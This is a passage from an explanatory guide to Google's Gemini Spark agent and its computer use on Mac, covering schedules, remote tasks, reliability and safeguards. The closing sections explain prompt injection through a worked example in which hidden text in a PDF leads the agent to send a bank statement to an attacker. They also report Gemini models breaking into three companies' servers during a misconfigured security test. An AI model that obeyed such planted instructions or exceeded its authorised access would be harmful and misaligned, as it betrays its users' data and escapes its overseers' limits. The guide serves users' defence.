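The agent may still be able to use a service after the user disconnects its app. Google notes that auto browse can use a wide range of websites even when the user has not connected the related apps. For example, if someone disconnects Dropbox from Gemini but stays signed in to Dropbox in Chrome, the agent could still use Dropbox there. The user can prevent this by signing out of the website or turning auto browse off.

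In November, Google also gave the agent ways to deal with businesses that offer no connection. It can phone them for users in the United States, except in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska, according to Rijo. It can also make purchases using a token in place of the user's card number. In July, Google had said that Spark would hand payments back to the user. These calls and purchases do not appear to depend on the Mac, so a Mac owner gains little by starting them in the Mac app.

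### Example: turning invoices into a budget

Google's example of building a budget from invoices uses both the Mac and Google's computers. Google describes the request and the resulting spreadsheet but not every step in between, so some of what follows is an inference from how the agent works.

Suppose the designer from the earlier example has corrected her Invoices folder and connected it to the agent. She asks for a budget spreadsheet based on her 12 latest invoices.

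1. **She types the request in the Mac app.** The app sends it to the model in Google's data centres. The invoices are still only on her Mac.
2. **The agent looks for the latest invoices.** The Mac app checks the connected folder and sends back the files' names and probably their dates. Google now has this information, but the contents of the invoices have not left the Mac.
3. **The agent reads the 12 PDFs.** The app sends their contents, or at least the relevant parts, to Google. The suppliers' names and the amounts are now in Google's data centres as well as on the Mac.
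4. **The model extracts the dates, suppliers and amounts.** It may use the remote computer to check the total. In that case, the figures, and possibly copies of the invoices, could remain there for later sessions.
5. **The agent creates the spreadsheet in Google Sheets.** It does this through her connection to Google Workspace, the group of services that includes Sheets and Drive. The spreadsheet is stored in her Google Drive, where she can open it from any computer.
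6. **The agent reports the result in the task thread.** Google keeps the thread in her Gemini activity, including any amounts the agent mentions.

The original PDFs stay in the same folder on the Mac. If she later doesn't want Google to have this information, she would need to delete the spreadsheet, delete the task from her Gemini activity, and clear any data from the remote computer.

If one supplier kept its invoices on a website, the agent could use auto browse to find the missing invoice through her existing login in Chrome, or open the site in the remote browser and ask her to sign in. If the supplier emailed its invoices, the agent could look in Gmail without a browser. She could save it some work by saying where to look, for example, "Use the Invoices folder, but get the November phone bill from Gmail."

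If she shares the spreadsheet with her accountant, an automatic update might have to wait for her approval, because Google requires users to review and confirm the agent's planned edits to shared spreadsheets. She could avoid this by keeping the original private and sending the accountant a copy each month.

Keeping the budget up to date is harder than creating it. The agent can change the spreadsheet while the Mac is off, because it's in Google Drive, but it can't collect a new invoice from the Mac's hard drive until the Mac is available again. If she wants updates while travelling with her laptop closed, she could save new invoices in Google Drive instead.

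## Running tasks on a schedule or from a phone

The agent can start work when nobody is at the Mac. Users can schedule a task to start at a set time or after an event, and since July 2026 they have also been able to send tasks to the Mac from a phone. The Mac must still be on for any task that involves its files.

### Schedules based on time

A time-based schedule can run once or repeat hourly, daily, weekly, monthly or yearly. In one of Google's examples, the agent looks through the user's emails, calendar and Drive at 7 am every day and suggests what to prioritise.

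The user can describe a schedule in a task thread and let Gemini set it up, or fill in a form with a name, a time and instructions. The "Run now" command starts a new schedule immediately. Using it once while at the Mac is worthwhile because macOS shows its permission requests on the Mac's own screen, and a request that first appears during a later run may come when nobody is there to answer it.

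Start times are approximate, and heavy traffic in Gemini can delay tasks. Schedules stay in the time zone where the user created them. A 7 am summary set up in New York arrives at noon in London, unless the user asks Gemini to change the schedule to the new time zone.

### Schedules triggered by events

The agent can also start a task in response to an email or news about a topic. A Gmail monitor starts one when a message matches a Gmail filter, such as one for a particular sender. In Google's example, the user's manager emails a request, and the agent helps with the work and drafts a reply. A filter can recognise the manager's address, but the agent presumably has to read each message to decide whether it contains a request.

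Topic monitors follow subjects outside the inbox. Google announced them on 30 June with the Mac release, and said Spark could watch blogs, news sites, social media, finance, shopping, weather and sport. Spark could send highlights and analysis after a football match, or a financial report when a stock reached a certain price. It could probably do some of this before then, since Google described schedules as "now better at" monitoring topics in that day's change log.

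In the announcement, Google promised reactions "in real time", with football news arriving "the moment the match ends". But on its help page, Google advises against using monitors for fast-moving data or urgent jobs, such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale. The help page is the safer guide. A match report is still useful 20 minutes late, but a share price may have moved by then, so someone who wants to sell at a particular price is better off placing an order with a broker.

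Google does not list a trigger for new files in a connected folder, so a user who wants to keep a Downloads folder tidy would need to schedule a daily check, or an hourly one on a paid plan. For the designer in the earlier examples, a weekly check for new invoices would probably be enough.

### Using a skill in a scheduled task

Reusable skills are especially useful in schedules because the user may not be around to answer questions. The user can type "/" in the schedule's instructions and pick a skill by name. The agent can also choose a relevant skill itself, but naming one is more predictable.

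Suppose the designer schedules "Update my budget with new invoices" for every Friday. The agent could again mistake a quote for an invoice. She could write a skill with these rules:

- Count a document as an invoice only if it has an invoice number and a payment date.
- Leave quotes out of the budget.
- Put uncertain documents in a separate list for me to check.
- Finish with the names of all the files you read.

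The schedule would then determine when the agent updates the budget, and the skill would determine how. She could also use the skill when she asks for an update herself. The agent could still misclassify documents despite the rules, but the two lists would make mistakes easier to find on Friday evening.

### Pausing, changing and deleting schedules

The user can pause or resume a schedule from its task's work panel or from the Schedules page, which covers all tasks. That page groups schedules as ongoing, paused or completed. A completed schedule cannot run again, so the user has to create a new one.

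Users can edit the time and instructions of a time-based schedule directly, but they have to ask Gemini to change the trigger of an email or topic monitor.

Deleting a task thread also deletes every schedule in it, so someone who clears out old threads could cancel a weekly report by accident. Checking the thread's work panel for schedules first is safer.

### When 15 tasks are already running

A scheduled task that comes due when the agent is already running 15 tasks, its limit, "will not run", according to Google. Google does not promise to start it later, so it is safest to assume that the agent skips that run. A monthly report, for example, would then not arrive until the next month.

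Most people will rarely have 15 tasks running at once, but they could reach the limit by setting many schedules for the same time. With 20 schedules due at 7 am on Monday, up to five might not run. Spreading them over the morning would make this less likely.

It is unclear whether a task waiting for the user's approval counts as running. If it does, a few unanswered requests from the night before could block the morning's scheduled tasks. Users with many scheduled tasks may want to answer these requests, or stop the tasks that made them, before going to bed.

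### Sending a job to the Mac from a phone

Remote control, which Google released on 14 July, lets users give the agent a job from a phone and have it do the work on the Mac. 9to5Google had reported that the feature would work from the Gemini website as well as the mobile app, so users could start a job on the Mac from another computer.

The user first has to set up the agent on the Mac, and should connect any folders the job needs before leaving home.

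The phone appears to let the user choose among several Macs. Before the release, Android Authority's *Google could soon let you control desktop Gemini from your phone* described text for the feature hidden in Google's Android app, including a menu titled "Select a computer" with the reminder "Make sure your Mac is online". Other messages showed when the Mac was last seen, that it was unavailable, or that the user had disabled it. Google may have changed these screens before the release.

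Users approve Spark's actions remotely by responding to its requests. On 13 July, the day before it released remote control, Google added more detail to the notifications Spark sends when it needs input. The detail matters on a phone because "Approve this change?" is hard to answer without knowing which file would change. Spark doesn't send a mobile notification if the user is already active in that task's thread on the Gemini website.

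In November, Google added two more ways to start a task, beginning in the United States. Users can text Gemini or forward an email to it, according to the announcement quoted by らぼまる. Forwarding is convenient when the email already contains what the agent needs, such as a bill or an invitation. It is unclear whether tasks started by text or email can use files on the Mac, so the Gemini app is the safer choice for tasks that need them.

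### Example: finding a sales report

Google's example of remote control is asking Spark to find a sales report on the Mac, extract the total revenue and email it to the user. In *Gemini Spark can now automate your most repetitive desktop tasks*, Sood (2026) imagines someone commuting home who wants the figure from last week's report before she reaches her desk.

The task would probably go like this:

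1. **The commuter sends the request from her phone.** She selects her Mac if the app asks which computer to use.
2. **The agent searches the connected folders.** The Gemini app on the Mac has to be open and online for this.
3. **The agent reads the report and finds the total.** The relevant contents of the file go to Google.
4. **The agent writes the email and asks for approval.** Google designed Spark to ask before sending emails, and it mentions no exception for emails to oneself.
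5. **The commuter approves the email on her phone.** The agent sends it through Gmail.

If she misses the request for approval, the email may not come before she arrives. She could avoid this by asking the agent to put the figure in the task thread, which she can read on her phone.

The agent could also find the wrong report. Suppose the folder contains a draft with total revenue of $45,900 and a final version with $48,200. An email that gives only the total would not show which file the agent used. A better request would be: "Find the final sales report for last week. Tell me the total revenue, the file name and the page where you found it. If there is more than one version, ask me which to use."

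Remote control is most useful for files that people have not put in Google Drive or another online service.

### What works after the laptop is closed

Google's *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in July's Gemini Drop* (2026) advertised that Spark could get things done "24/7, even after closing your laptop". This is true of tasks that use only online services and Google's remote computer, but not of tasks that need files on a sleeping Mac.

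| Task | What happens if the Mac is asleep or off |
|---|---|
| Summarise Gmail and Calendar every morning | It can run |
| Watch the news for a topic | It can run |
| Update a spreadsheet in Google Drive | It can run, but without new information from the Mac |
| Sort PDFs in a connected folder | It has to wait for the Mac |
| Find a sales report on the Mac | It has to wait for the Mac |

Google's help pages conflict on whether schedules run while the user's device is off. On the page about schedules, Google says Spark runs in the cloud and "keeps working even if your device is turned off". But on the main help page, in a list of what happens when the user turns Spark off, Google says schedules will not run "if your device is off".

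The first statement is more likely to be right for online tasks, because it matches how the agent works and what Google advertises. The second may refer only to schedules that need the Mac, or it may be a mistake. Users can check by scheduling a news summary ten minutes ahead, shutting down the Mac and seeing whether the summary appears on their phone.

It is less clear what happens when a schedule needs both the Mac and online services. If the Mac is asleep on Friday, the agent might postpone the designer's budget update, report a failure, or update the spreadsheet without the new invoices. The last would be the worst, because the budget would look current when it wasn't. She could add an instruction to her skill: "If you can't reach the Invoices folder, don't update the budget. Tell me."

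### Keeping the Mac awake

The Mac app's "Keep this Mac awake to run tasks" setting prevents the Mac from sleeping while the Gemini app is open, according to 9to5Google. It appears to be off by default, so anyone who wants the agent to work on local files overnight should turn it on. In the launch version, it is under Gemini Spark in the app's settings.

The setting does not help if the user quits the Gemini app, shuts down the Mac or loses the internet connection. It probably does not keep a MacBook awake with the lid closed either, since closing the lid normally puts the computer to sleep even when an app is set to keep it awake. The safest arrangement is to leave the laptop open and plugged in, with the screen locked if other people are around. A desktop Mac suits these tasks better.

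A task may not finish even if the Mac stays awake. If the agent can't back up a file at 2 am and stops to ask for approval, the user may wake up to a half-sorted folder. Turning off the backup alert would let the agent continue, but it might then damage a file that has no backup, which for most people is worse than an unfinished task.

### When the user cannot stop a task

Scheduled tasks can run when the user has no internet connection. Google warns that in this case "you may not be able to stop Gemini from completing an unintended action". Some actions need the user's confirmation, but Google does not promise this for every action. It advises against scheduling tasks that involve sensitive information or actions.

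For example, someone might schedule the agent to archive newsletters every morning and then board a ten-hour flight. If the agent starts archiving messages from their bank by mistake, they can't press Stop until they get online. Closing the laptop would not stop the agent, because it is working in Gmail from Google's computers. It would stop only work that depends on the Mac, such as renaming files in a connected folder.

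Before a long trip, users can pause schedules that change or send things and leave those that only produce summaries running. They can also write schedules so that mistakes are easy to fix. An agent that drafts replies for the user to review can do less harm than one that sends them, and a budget update that creates a new copy each week leaves the previous version intact.

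## How Gemini operates Mac apps by clicking and typing

On 19 November 2026, Google added a feature called computer use to the Gemini app for Mac. It lets Gemini operate ordinary programs through their on-screen interfaces by clicking buttons, typing, opening menus and filling in forms. Friedman (2026) announced the feature in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* as a way to automate repetitive work in apps and on websites.

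### Changing a file and operating an app

Software can rename a PDF in a connected folder by giving macOS a direct command with the old and new names. The command either works or returns an error.

With computer use, Gemini would have to find the PDF in a Finder window, click its name, type the new one and press Return. It would then look at the window again to see whether the rename had worked. If it clicked the file above the PDF by mistake, it would rename the wrong document, and macOS would not report an error.

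Connected folders are therefore the better choice for sorting and renaming files. Computer use is for jobs that file commands can't do. For example, a photo editor may only let you change a picture's colours through its own sliders and menus.

| | Connected folders | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| On the Mac since | 30 June 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| What Gemini works on | Documents in folders the user has linked | The windows of apps and websites |
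| How it can tell that a step failed | An error message | A new picture of the screen |
| Typical mistake | Putting a file in the wrong category | Clicking or typing in the wrong place |

### What the July version could do in apps

The only apps needed for the examples in Google's launch post for Spark were online services such as Google Sheets and Gmail, although Google also said there that Spark could work across "your desktop files and apps", which sounds like control of Mac programs.

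9to5Google did not describe any setting in the launch version for choosing which apps Spark could use. Google's post most likely used "apps" to mean online services. Someone who bought an Ultra subscription in July probably could not have used Spark to edit pictures in a Mac photo program.

Gemini could already put text into other Mac programs through a separate voice feature, Speak to Window. The user holds the fn key and speaks, and Gemini adds its response to the active window. Google's *Gemini for macOS adds new natural language capabilities* gives the example of turning highlighted notes into an executive summary. The user chooses the window and the text, so Gemini doesn't have to navigate the program itself. It can still put the result in the wrong place if the user switches windows while waiting, because it acts in whichever window is active when the response is ready.

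### How Gemini chooses each click

Google's *Computer Use*, a guide for software developers, describes the process as a loop. The Mac app probably works in much the same way, though some details may differ:

1. The app sends the model the user's request and a screenshot.
2. The model finds the control it needs and proposes an action, such as a click at a particular position, with a short reason.
3. A safety system allows the action, blocks it or requires the user's approval.
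4. If the action can go ahead, the app carries it out.
5. The app takes another screenshot and sends it to the model, which proposes the next action.

The model gives positions on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, whatever the size of the screen. In one of Google's examples, it proposes a click at 450 across and 120 down, with the reason "Click the search box to type the destination." On a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels, the app would convert this as follows:

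- 450 ÷ 1,000 × 1,440 = 648 pixels from the left
- 120 ÷ 1,000 × 900 = 108 pixels from the top

One unit across the grid is about 1.4 pixels on that screen, which is precise enough for almost any button. On a monitor 5,120 pixels wide, a unit is about 5 pixels. Gemini could still press buttons there, but it might struggle to position a line exactly in a drawing program.

Even a simple request can take several rounds. *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* (Schmid, 2026) gives the example of opening Settings and turning on dark mode. The model might have to open Settings, find the display options and press a switch, with a new screenshot after each action.

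A misplaced click can also make the next action harmful. In Google's sample code, the program clicks a text box, selects everything in it, deletes it and types the new text. This works well for replacing an old search, but if the click landed in a document instead, the same keystrokes could erase the document's text. The Mac app may protect against this, but the risk is a good reason to save or duplicate important documents first.

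### Google's example tasks

Google's examples include work in creative software as well as forms. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s Gemini Can Now Control Mac Devices on Users’ Behalf* (2026), a Bloomberg story, Gemini can help colour-grade a batch of photos (adjust their colours, often to give them a consistent look) in the user's preferred design program. It can also examine photos of clothes in a folder and prepare the items for sale on resale websites.

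A picture in GadgetBond's *Gemini for Mac can now automate desktop tasks in the background* (2026) shows a harder job, with a preview from the 3D program Blender. The user has asked Gemini to turn a sketch of a butterfly into a 3D model and rig it so that its parts can move. The request includes "@Computer use", so users can apparently ask for the feature by name. The picture doesn't show how many attempts this took or whether the butterfly moved properly.

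The clothing example is probably closer to what most people would try. Suppose the designer from the earlier examples wants to sell ten items. For each one, Gemini might:

1. open the photo and identify the item
2. start a new listing on the resale website
3. type a title and description
4. choose the category, size and condition
5. attach the photo
6. save the listing as a draft.

Gemini could probably identify a blue denim jacket from a photo, but it could not read the size if the label isn't visible, or detect a stain on the back if the photo shows only the front. The designer could put these details in the file names, such as "denim-jacket-medium-stain-on-back.jpg", and ask Gemini to leave a field blank when it isn't sure. She should also ask for draft listings, so she can check the prices before the clothes go on sale.

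### Who can use it

Deccan Chronicle reported that computer use was available at launch in the United States to subscribers to Google AI Plus, Pro and Ultra. That included Google's cheapest paid plan, but not free accounts.

This is wider access than Google has clearly promised for connected folders. *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You* (Levytam, 2026) states that paid subscribers can have Gemini work across files, desktop apps and websites. Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States therefore seem to get some help with files, even if they cannot connect a folder as Ultra subscribers can. They may have to rely on Gemini operating Finder, which is slower and more error-prone.

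### macOS permissions

For computer use, an app must see what other programs display and control them, both of which macOS normally prevents. In May, 9to5Google found signs in the app's code that Gemini would use separate permissions for screen access and Accessibility to do this.

These permissions are broad. For example, when granting Accessibility, a user cannot allow control of a photo editor but refuse control of Mail. A user who has already turned on Accessibility may not need to grant it again for computer use, so it is worth checking the setting before the first task.

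The screen permission also affects what reaches Google, because the app has to send the AI model screenshots of the windows Gemini is using. If Gemini opens an email to copy an address, the screenshot may include the subject lines of other messages in the inbox. Closing unrelated windows and documents before a task reduces what a screenshot can show.

### Choosing which apps Gemini may use

Gemini's own settings can narrow this access. A version Google was testing in September had lists of allowed and disallowed apps, according to *Gemini's next desktop upgrade could let it handle tasks across your apps* (Keverenge, 2026). Google may have changed these controls before the November release, and it is unclear what Gemini does with an app on neither list.

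A sensible approach is to allow only the programs a task needs. For colour grading, that might be one photo editor. These apps deserve particular caution:

- **Finder** can open folders that the user has not connected to Gemini. Anyone who allows it should assume that the list of connected folders no longer limits what Gemini can reach.
- **Terminal**, where users control the Mac with typed commands, can delete many files at once.
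- **System Settings** contains the permissions that restrict Gemini and other apps.
- **Password managers** may display passwords, which could then appear in a screenshot.

As with connected apps, blocking a Mac app may not block the same service on the web. If the user blocks Apple's Mail, Gemini may still reach email through an allowed browser that is signed in to Gmail.

### When Gemini asks first

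According to Google's developer guide, the safety system can require approval for actions such as making payments, sending messages, creating accounts, accepting legal terms, and changing or deleting stored data. Developers can turn off some of these checks. The guide doesn't list which ones Google uses in its own Mac app.

For actions with serious consequences, Google suggests that the agent do the preparation and ask the user before the last step. For a clothing listing, it would fill in the whole form and stop before clicking "Publish". The user can then review the finished listing, but this doesn't prevent mistakes that take effect earlier, such as an edit that the photo program saves automatically.

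The user should check the listing itself before approving it, because a question such as "Publish this item?" wouldn't show that Gemini had typed $4 instead of $40.

### Working in a background window

Levytam reports that Gemini can use apps and websites in a background window. The user could answer email, for example, while Gemini prepares listings.

It is unclear how Google separates Gemini's clicks from the user's. Gemini may press some controls through Accessibility, which lets a program activate a button without moving the pointer. It is still safer not to edit a document while Gemini is using it. If the user moves a paragraph after Gemini takes a screenshot, Gemini's next click may land in the wrong place.

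As with connected folders, the Mac has to stay awake and online. A locked screen may also be a problem for computer use, even if tasks in connected folders can continue with the screen locked. Trying a short, harmless task with the screen locked is a good way to check before leaving computer use running overnight.

### How to interrupt it

If clicking Stop doesn't interrupt Gemini, quitting the Gemini app should prevent further clicks, because the app performs them. Disconnecting the Mac from the internet should soon stop them too, although an action that has already reached the Mac may still happen.

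Stopping Gemini does not undo its earlier actions. The user should check the program it was using before closing any windows. Command-Z may reverse the last few edits, but many programs clear their undo history when they close a document.

Closing only the window that Gemini is working in is less reliable, since Gemini may open it again.

### Why small errors add up

A task with many clicks can fail often even if Gemini is very good at each one. Suppose it gets each step right 98% of the time, every step has to be right, and it never corrects a mistake. If errors are independent, meaning that one does not make another more or less likely, the chance of completing 30 steps is:

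0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55, or 55%

The 98% figure is an assumption, not a measurement of Gemini. The table shows how the result changes with reliability and the length of the task:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

To complete a 30-step task 90% of the time, Gemini would need to get about 99.65% of steps right, which means making roughly one-sixth as many errors as at 98%.

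Shortening a task helps too. To make the same edits to 40 pictures in a photo editor, Gemini could adjust one and copy its settings to the rest, instead of moving the same sliders 40 times. The user can suggest this in the request.

### Why real tasks differ from the calculation

Gemini can correct some of its mistakes because it looks at the screen after each action. If it opens the Edit menu instead of the File menu, it can close the Edit menu and try again. If Gemini made an error in 2% of steps but repaired half of those errors, its effective reliability would be 99% per step, and its chance of completing 30 steps would rise from 55% to 74%.

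Gemini can only fix mistakes it notices. A failed click on "Save" may leave an obvious message on the screen, but a wrong size in a clothing listing looks just like a correct one. Gemini also cannot undo some actions, so it can delete a draft email but cannot take back a sent email that the recipient has read.

Errors are not independent either. If Gemini misinterprets one program's controls, it may make mistakes throughout that program and few elsewhere. Suppose half of all tasks involve easy programs, where it gets every step right, and half involve difficult ones, where it gets 96% right. The average is still 98% per step. But if each task takes 30 steps, it completes all the easy tasks and about 29% of the difficult ones, or roughly 65% overall instead of 55%.

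That average would be misleading for someone who mostly uses the difficult program. Success on a few web form tasks is weak evidence of how well Gemini will perform in Blender.

One mistake can also make another more likely. A misplaced click might open an unfamiliar window that Gemini then has to get out of. Google warns developers that unexpected pop-ups, notifications and layout changes can disrupt the model. Turning on a Focus mode on the Mac prevents some of these disruptions by silencing notifications. Google also suggests instructing an agent to ask the user to take over if it gets stuck in a loop.

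Many tasks can succeed in part. If each of the designer's ten listings takes 12 steps, and each step succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that all ten listings are right is about 9%. But each listing has a 78% chance of being right, so she could expect about eight good ones. Correcting the other two might still be quicker than writing all ten herself, provided she can find the mistakes.

She would also have to wait. Google's sample code pauses for at least a second after each action, so 120 actions would add at least two minutes of pauses, plus the time the model needs to choose each action. The model also has to process a new screenshot for each action, which is likely to use more of her allowance than reading a file directly.

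### What benchmarks measure

Researchers test computer use with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a well-known benchmark for desktop programs. It contains 369 tasks, many of them in programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the GIMP image editor. Some tasks require several programs.

The agent works in a virtual machine that already contains the files it needs. When it finishes, a script checks the outcome, such as whether a spreadsheet has the correct values. The main score is the percentage of tasks completed. By the simple calculation above, a score of 75% on tasks of 15 steps each would correspond to about 98% reliability per step.

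The human baseline is about 72% of tasks completed. The people tested were computer science students who had not seen the tasks before and did not necessarily know the programs. Someone who uses a photo editor every day would probably do better in that program. The best AI model in the original study completed about 12% of tasks, but leading models have since passed the human baseline.

Google has said less about the model behind the Mac feature. Its developer guide recommends Gemini 3.8 Flash for computer use and describes it as offering "high-accuracy UI interaction", but gives no benchmark score with that description. It is unclear whether the Mac app uses this model. The guide lists no Gemini 4 models for computer use, but Google provides Gemini 4 Hydrogen to free users of Tasks, so a score for Gemini 3.8 Flash might not apply to the Mac app.

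Results for Google's older models are a poor guide to how well Gemini operates Mac apps. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, from October 2025, was mainly for web browsers. According to 9to5Google, Google said the model showed "strong promise" on AndroidWorld, a benchmark for operating phones, but was "not yet optimized for desktop OS-level control". Google has since added support for desktop programs, so that limitation doesn't apply to its current models.

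Even a model with an excellent OSWorld score might not work well on a particular Mac. OSWorld's main tasks run on Linux, where menus and windows differ from those in macOS. Each task also has a definite goal and starts from a prepared screen, while a Mac owner may have 30 browser tabs and three versions of the same document open, and may ask for something as vague as "make these photos look nicer".

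A benchmark also resets the virtual machine for the next task, so a mistake does no lasting harm. On a personal Mac, however, Gemini may be working with the owner's only copy of a file. In its developer guide, Google recommends running computer use in a separate virtual machine or a similarly restricted environment, and advises against using it for critical decisions, sensitive data or actions where the user could not correct an error.

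A small trial in the intended program is more informative than a general score. The designer could duplicate five photos, ask Gemini to grade the copies, and count how many she would use without further changes. She should also time how long she spends checking them, because a job that saves 20 minutes of editing but takes 25 minutes to check is not worth handing over.

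## What can go wrong and what guards against it

The agent can do harm in three main ways. It can make a mistake, such as emailing the wrong figure. It can share private information more widely than the user intended. It can also follow instructions that an attacker has put in text it reads, such as an email or web page, which is called prompt injection.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card*, a safety document for an older model, groups the risks in much the same way. It lists deliberate misuse (including prompt injection), unintentional failures, and the release of sensitive or harmful information.

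| Harm | Example | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The agent emails a total from a draft report | Checking the result and keeping a backup |
| Oversharing | The agent gives a shop a home address when it only needed an email address | Connecting fewer accounts and folders |
| Prompt injection | Hidden text in a PDF leads the agent to send a bank statement to a stranger | Keeping private data out of tasks that read strangers' text |

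### Honest mistakes

Mistakes are probably the most common of these harms, because they don't need an attacker. How much they matter depends largely on whether the user can reverse them. The user can easily move a PDF that the agent put in the wrong folder, but can only send a correction if the agent emails a client the $45,900 figure from a draft report instead of the $48,200 figure from the final one.

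Users may also have little time to reverse a mistake. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* that the backups Gemini makes during computer use expire within 24 hours or after a new prompt. It is unclear whether the same limit applies to connected folders. It is safest to check the files before giving Gemini another prompt, however minor.

### Sharing more than the user meant

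The agent can give other companies details from connected folders, and Google warns that Gemini can also share information from chats, connected apps and Personal Intelligence, a feature that draws on what Gemini knows about the user. Gemini can also choose which websites to visit.

Suppose the designer from the earlier examples asks the agent for quotes for printing 500 brochures. It finds three printers and fills in their enquiry forms, adding her phone number, her client's name and the launch date of the client's product, which it found in her email. Nobody has attacked her, and each detail is relevant to a print job, but she may have promised the client to keep the launch secret.

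She could prevent this by listing what the agent may share: "Give them only the size, paper, quantity and my work email address."

### Why agents are exposed to prompt injection

Most programs keep commands and data apart. If someone types "delete this file" into a spreadsheet cell, the program only stores the words. An AI model receives both the user's request and the contents of a document as text, and has to work out which parts to follow. Developers can train it to ignore instructions in documents, but it may still follow them.

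The danger is greatest when an agent can do all of the following:

- read text written by strangers
- see private data
- send information to other people or websites.

An attacker can reach the agent through outside content it reads, find something worth stealing in the private data it can access, and get that data out through the agent's ability to send information. A chatbot that can only read one web page might give a false summary of it, but it has no private data, such as bank statements, for an attacker to steal. Gmail alone gives the agent all three abilities, because anyone can email the user, the inbox contains private messages, and the agent can send replies.

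According to Google, a malicious instruction could, for example, lead an agent to post private information on a public website, send the user's emails to an outside service, or install compromised software that keeps leaking data. Preventing the agent from sending data would not remove every risk, because an attacker might also want the agent to damage files.

### Example: a downloaded document with a hidden instruction

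Suppose the designer downloads a price list from a supplier she doesn't know. It looks normal but contains hidden text that the agent can read. Her Downloads folder is connected, and she asks the agent to sort it.

1. **The agent opens the price list to see what it is.** Google's filters may detect the hidden text and keep it from the model.
2. **The model reads the hidden text.** It may recognise that the text did not come from the designer and ignore it.
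3. **If the model obeys, it looks for private documents.** It can only open files in connected folders, but Downloads also contains her bank statements. The agent may also have access to her Gmail and Google Drive.
4. **The agent tries to send a statement to the attacker.** It should ask her before it sends an email or submits a web form. If she refuses, the statement does not reach the attacker by that route.
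5. **The designer checks the work panel.** She may notice that the agent opened a bank statement, but that would not look odd in a sorting task.

She could have made the third step less dangerous by moving the price list to its own folder and connecting only that folder.

Several safeguards in a row can be much stronger than one. If each of three safeguards stopped 90% of attacks and they failed independently, only one attack in 1,000 would get through. These figures are invented, and the safeguards probably don't fail independently. An attacker can keep changing a document until it passes the filter, and the model may also fail to recognize an attack that the filter missed.

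### Filters and training

To guard against prompt injection, Gemini may warn the user and either leave out the suspicious part of the material or use none of it, according to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*. For instance, if one email in an inbox contains an attack, Gemini may not summarise the inbox at all.

This safeguard can also be inconvenient. A stranger's email could stop the designer's morning summary from arriving, and a false alarm could leave a real invoice out of her budget. The warning is therefore worth reading even when the rest of the task seems to have gone well.

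Google described more of these defences in June 2025, when its main models were the Gemini 2.5 family. It trained the models on examples of attacks, used separate classifiers to detect malicious content, and removed suspicious links. It also reinforced the instructions telling the model to stick to the user's request. Google said it aimed to push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect or require more resources, a more modest goal than stopping every attack.

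For computer use, Google offers developers a tool that scans screenshots for hidden instructions, but they have to turn it on. It is unclear whether Google uses the tool in its own Mac app.

### Requests for confirmation

The agent's most visible safeguard is to ask the user before it takes certain actions. Google lists sending messages, making purchases, changing data, submitting web forms and using "Sign in with Google". The agent also asks before starting a task that involves browsing, and the user should then check which sites it plans to visit.

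Asking the user to approve actions can prevent harm even if an attacker has completely fooled the model, provided the software enforces this and the user notices the problem. But users may stop reading the requests. Suppose someone receives 20 a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. They would see a harmful request about once every 50 days, after approving nearly 1,000 harmless ones.

The approval request may also leave out important details. For example, "Send email to your accountant?" doesn't show the attachment or the full address. The user can check both by opening the draft, which is worth doing before approving any email that contains private information.

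Some actions, such as bulk changes to private items in Google Tasks, need no confirmation. Choosing "Always allow" removes more confirmation steps, and Cross reports that this permission carries over to later tasks. Users may have forgotten that they granted it when the agent reads a stranger's document days later.

*Gemini Agent Security Risks*, a risk rating from the security vendor Adversa AI, states that Spark can carry out scheduled tasks, including sending messages, without approval for each action. This conflicts with Google's list. Google is the more direct source, but it says only that the agent is "designed to" ask and that "some tasks" on a schedule may need confirmation. Users can test this by scheduling a harmless email to themselves and checking whether Spark asks for approval before sending it.

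### Signing in and paying by hand

Having the user take over the browser to enter a password protects the password better than the account. Once the user has signed in to a shop and returned control, the agent can see past orders and change the delivery address. The remote browser may also stay signed in for later tasks.

The user also has to make sure the sign-in page is genuine. The agent may have reached it through a link in an email or on another website, and a fake bank page can look just like the real one. Before typing a password, the user should check the web address or, for a bank, open the site without the agent's help.

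### Limits on websites and actions

Google says it restricts Spark's browsing to websites and actions relevant to the task. If the user asks for a restaurant booking, the agent should not open a bank's website, even if a restaurant review contains an instruction to do so.

This works best for narrow tasks, such as booking a table at a particular restaurant, which needs only one or two websites. Planning a holiday could reasonably involve airlines, hotels, maps, the user's calendar and dozens of travel blogs, so it is much harder to tell which actions don't belong. A relevant website can also contain text from strangers, such as hotel reviews.

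Google has added a separate AI model to Chrome to check what Gemini is doing. Bonggolto reports in *Google's new model stops Gemini from going rogue in Chrome* that Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for getting past the browser's new protections. Such rewards give people a reason to report a flaw instead of selling it, though they don't show how many flaws remain.

### Isolated machines

If the agent runs a harmful program on the remote computer, isolation should keep the program away from the Mac's hard drive and from other customers' machines.

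Isolating the remote computer does not protect what the user has already given the agent. A harmful program there might still read invoices that the agent copied to it. Google advises deleting the remote browser's data and the saved code and files in case compromised software remains after a task. The agent's work in connected folders and in Chrome on the Mac takes place outside the remote computer.

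Isolation also depends on people setting it up correctly. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Irregular, a security firm, mistakenly gave Gemini models access to the open web during a test in May. The models broke into three companies' servers but reportedly took no information. The test shows that one wrong setting can undermine isolation. However, it was a hacking exercise and did not involve Spark, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave during routine work such as sorting invoices.

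Software flaws can weaken isolation too. Adversa AI cites CVE-2026-0628, a flaw in the Gemini panel in Chrome that let a malicious browser extension get around the isolation and reach local files and the camera. Mac owners who use auto browse can reduce this kind of risk by keeping Chrome up to date and removing extensions they don't need.

### Refusing prohibited tasks

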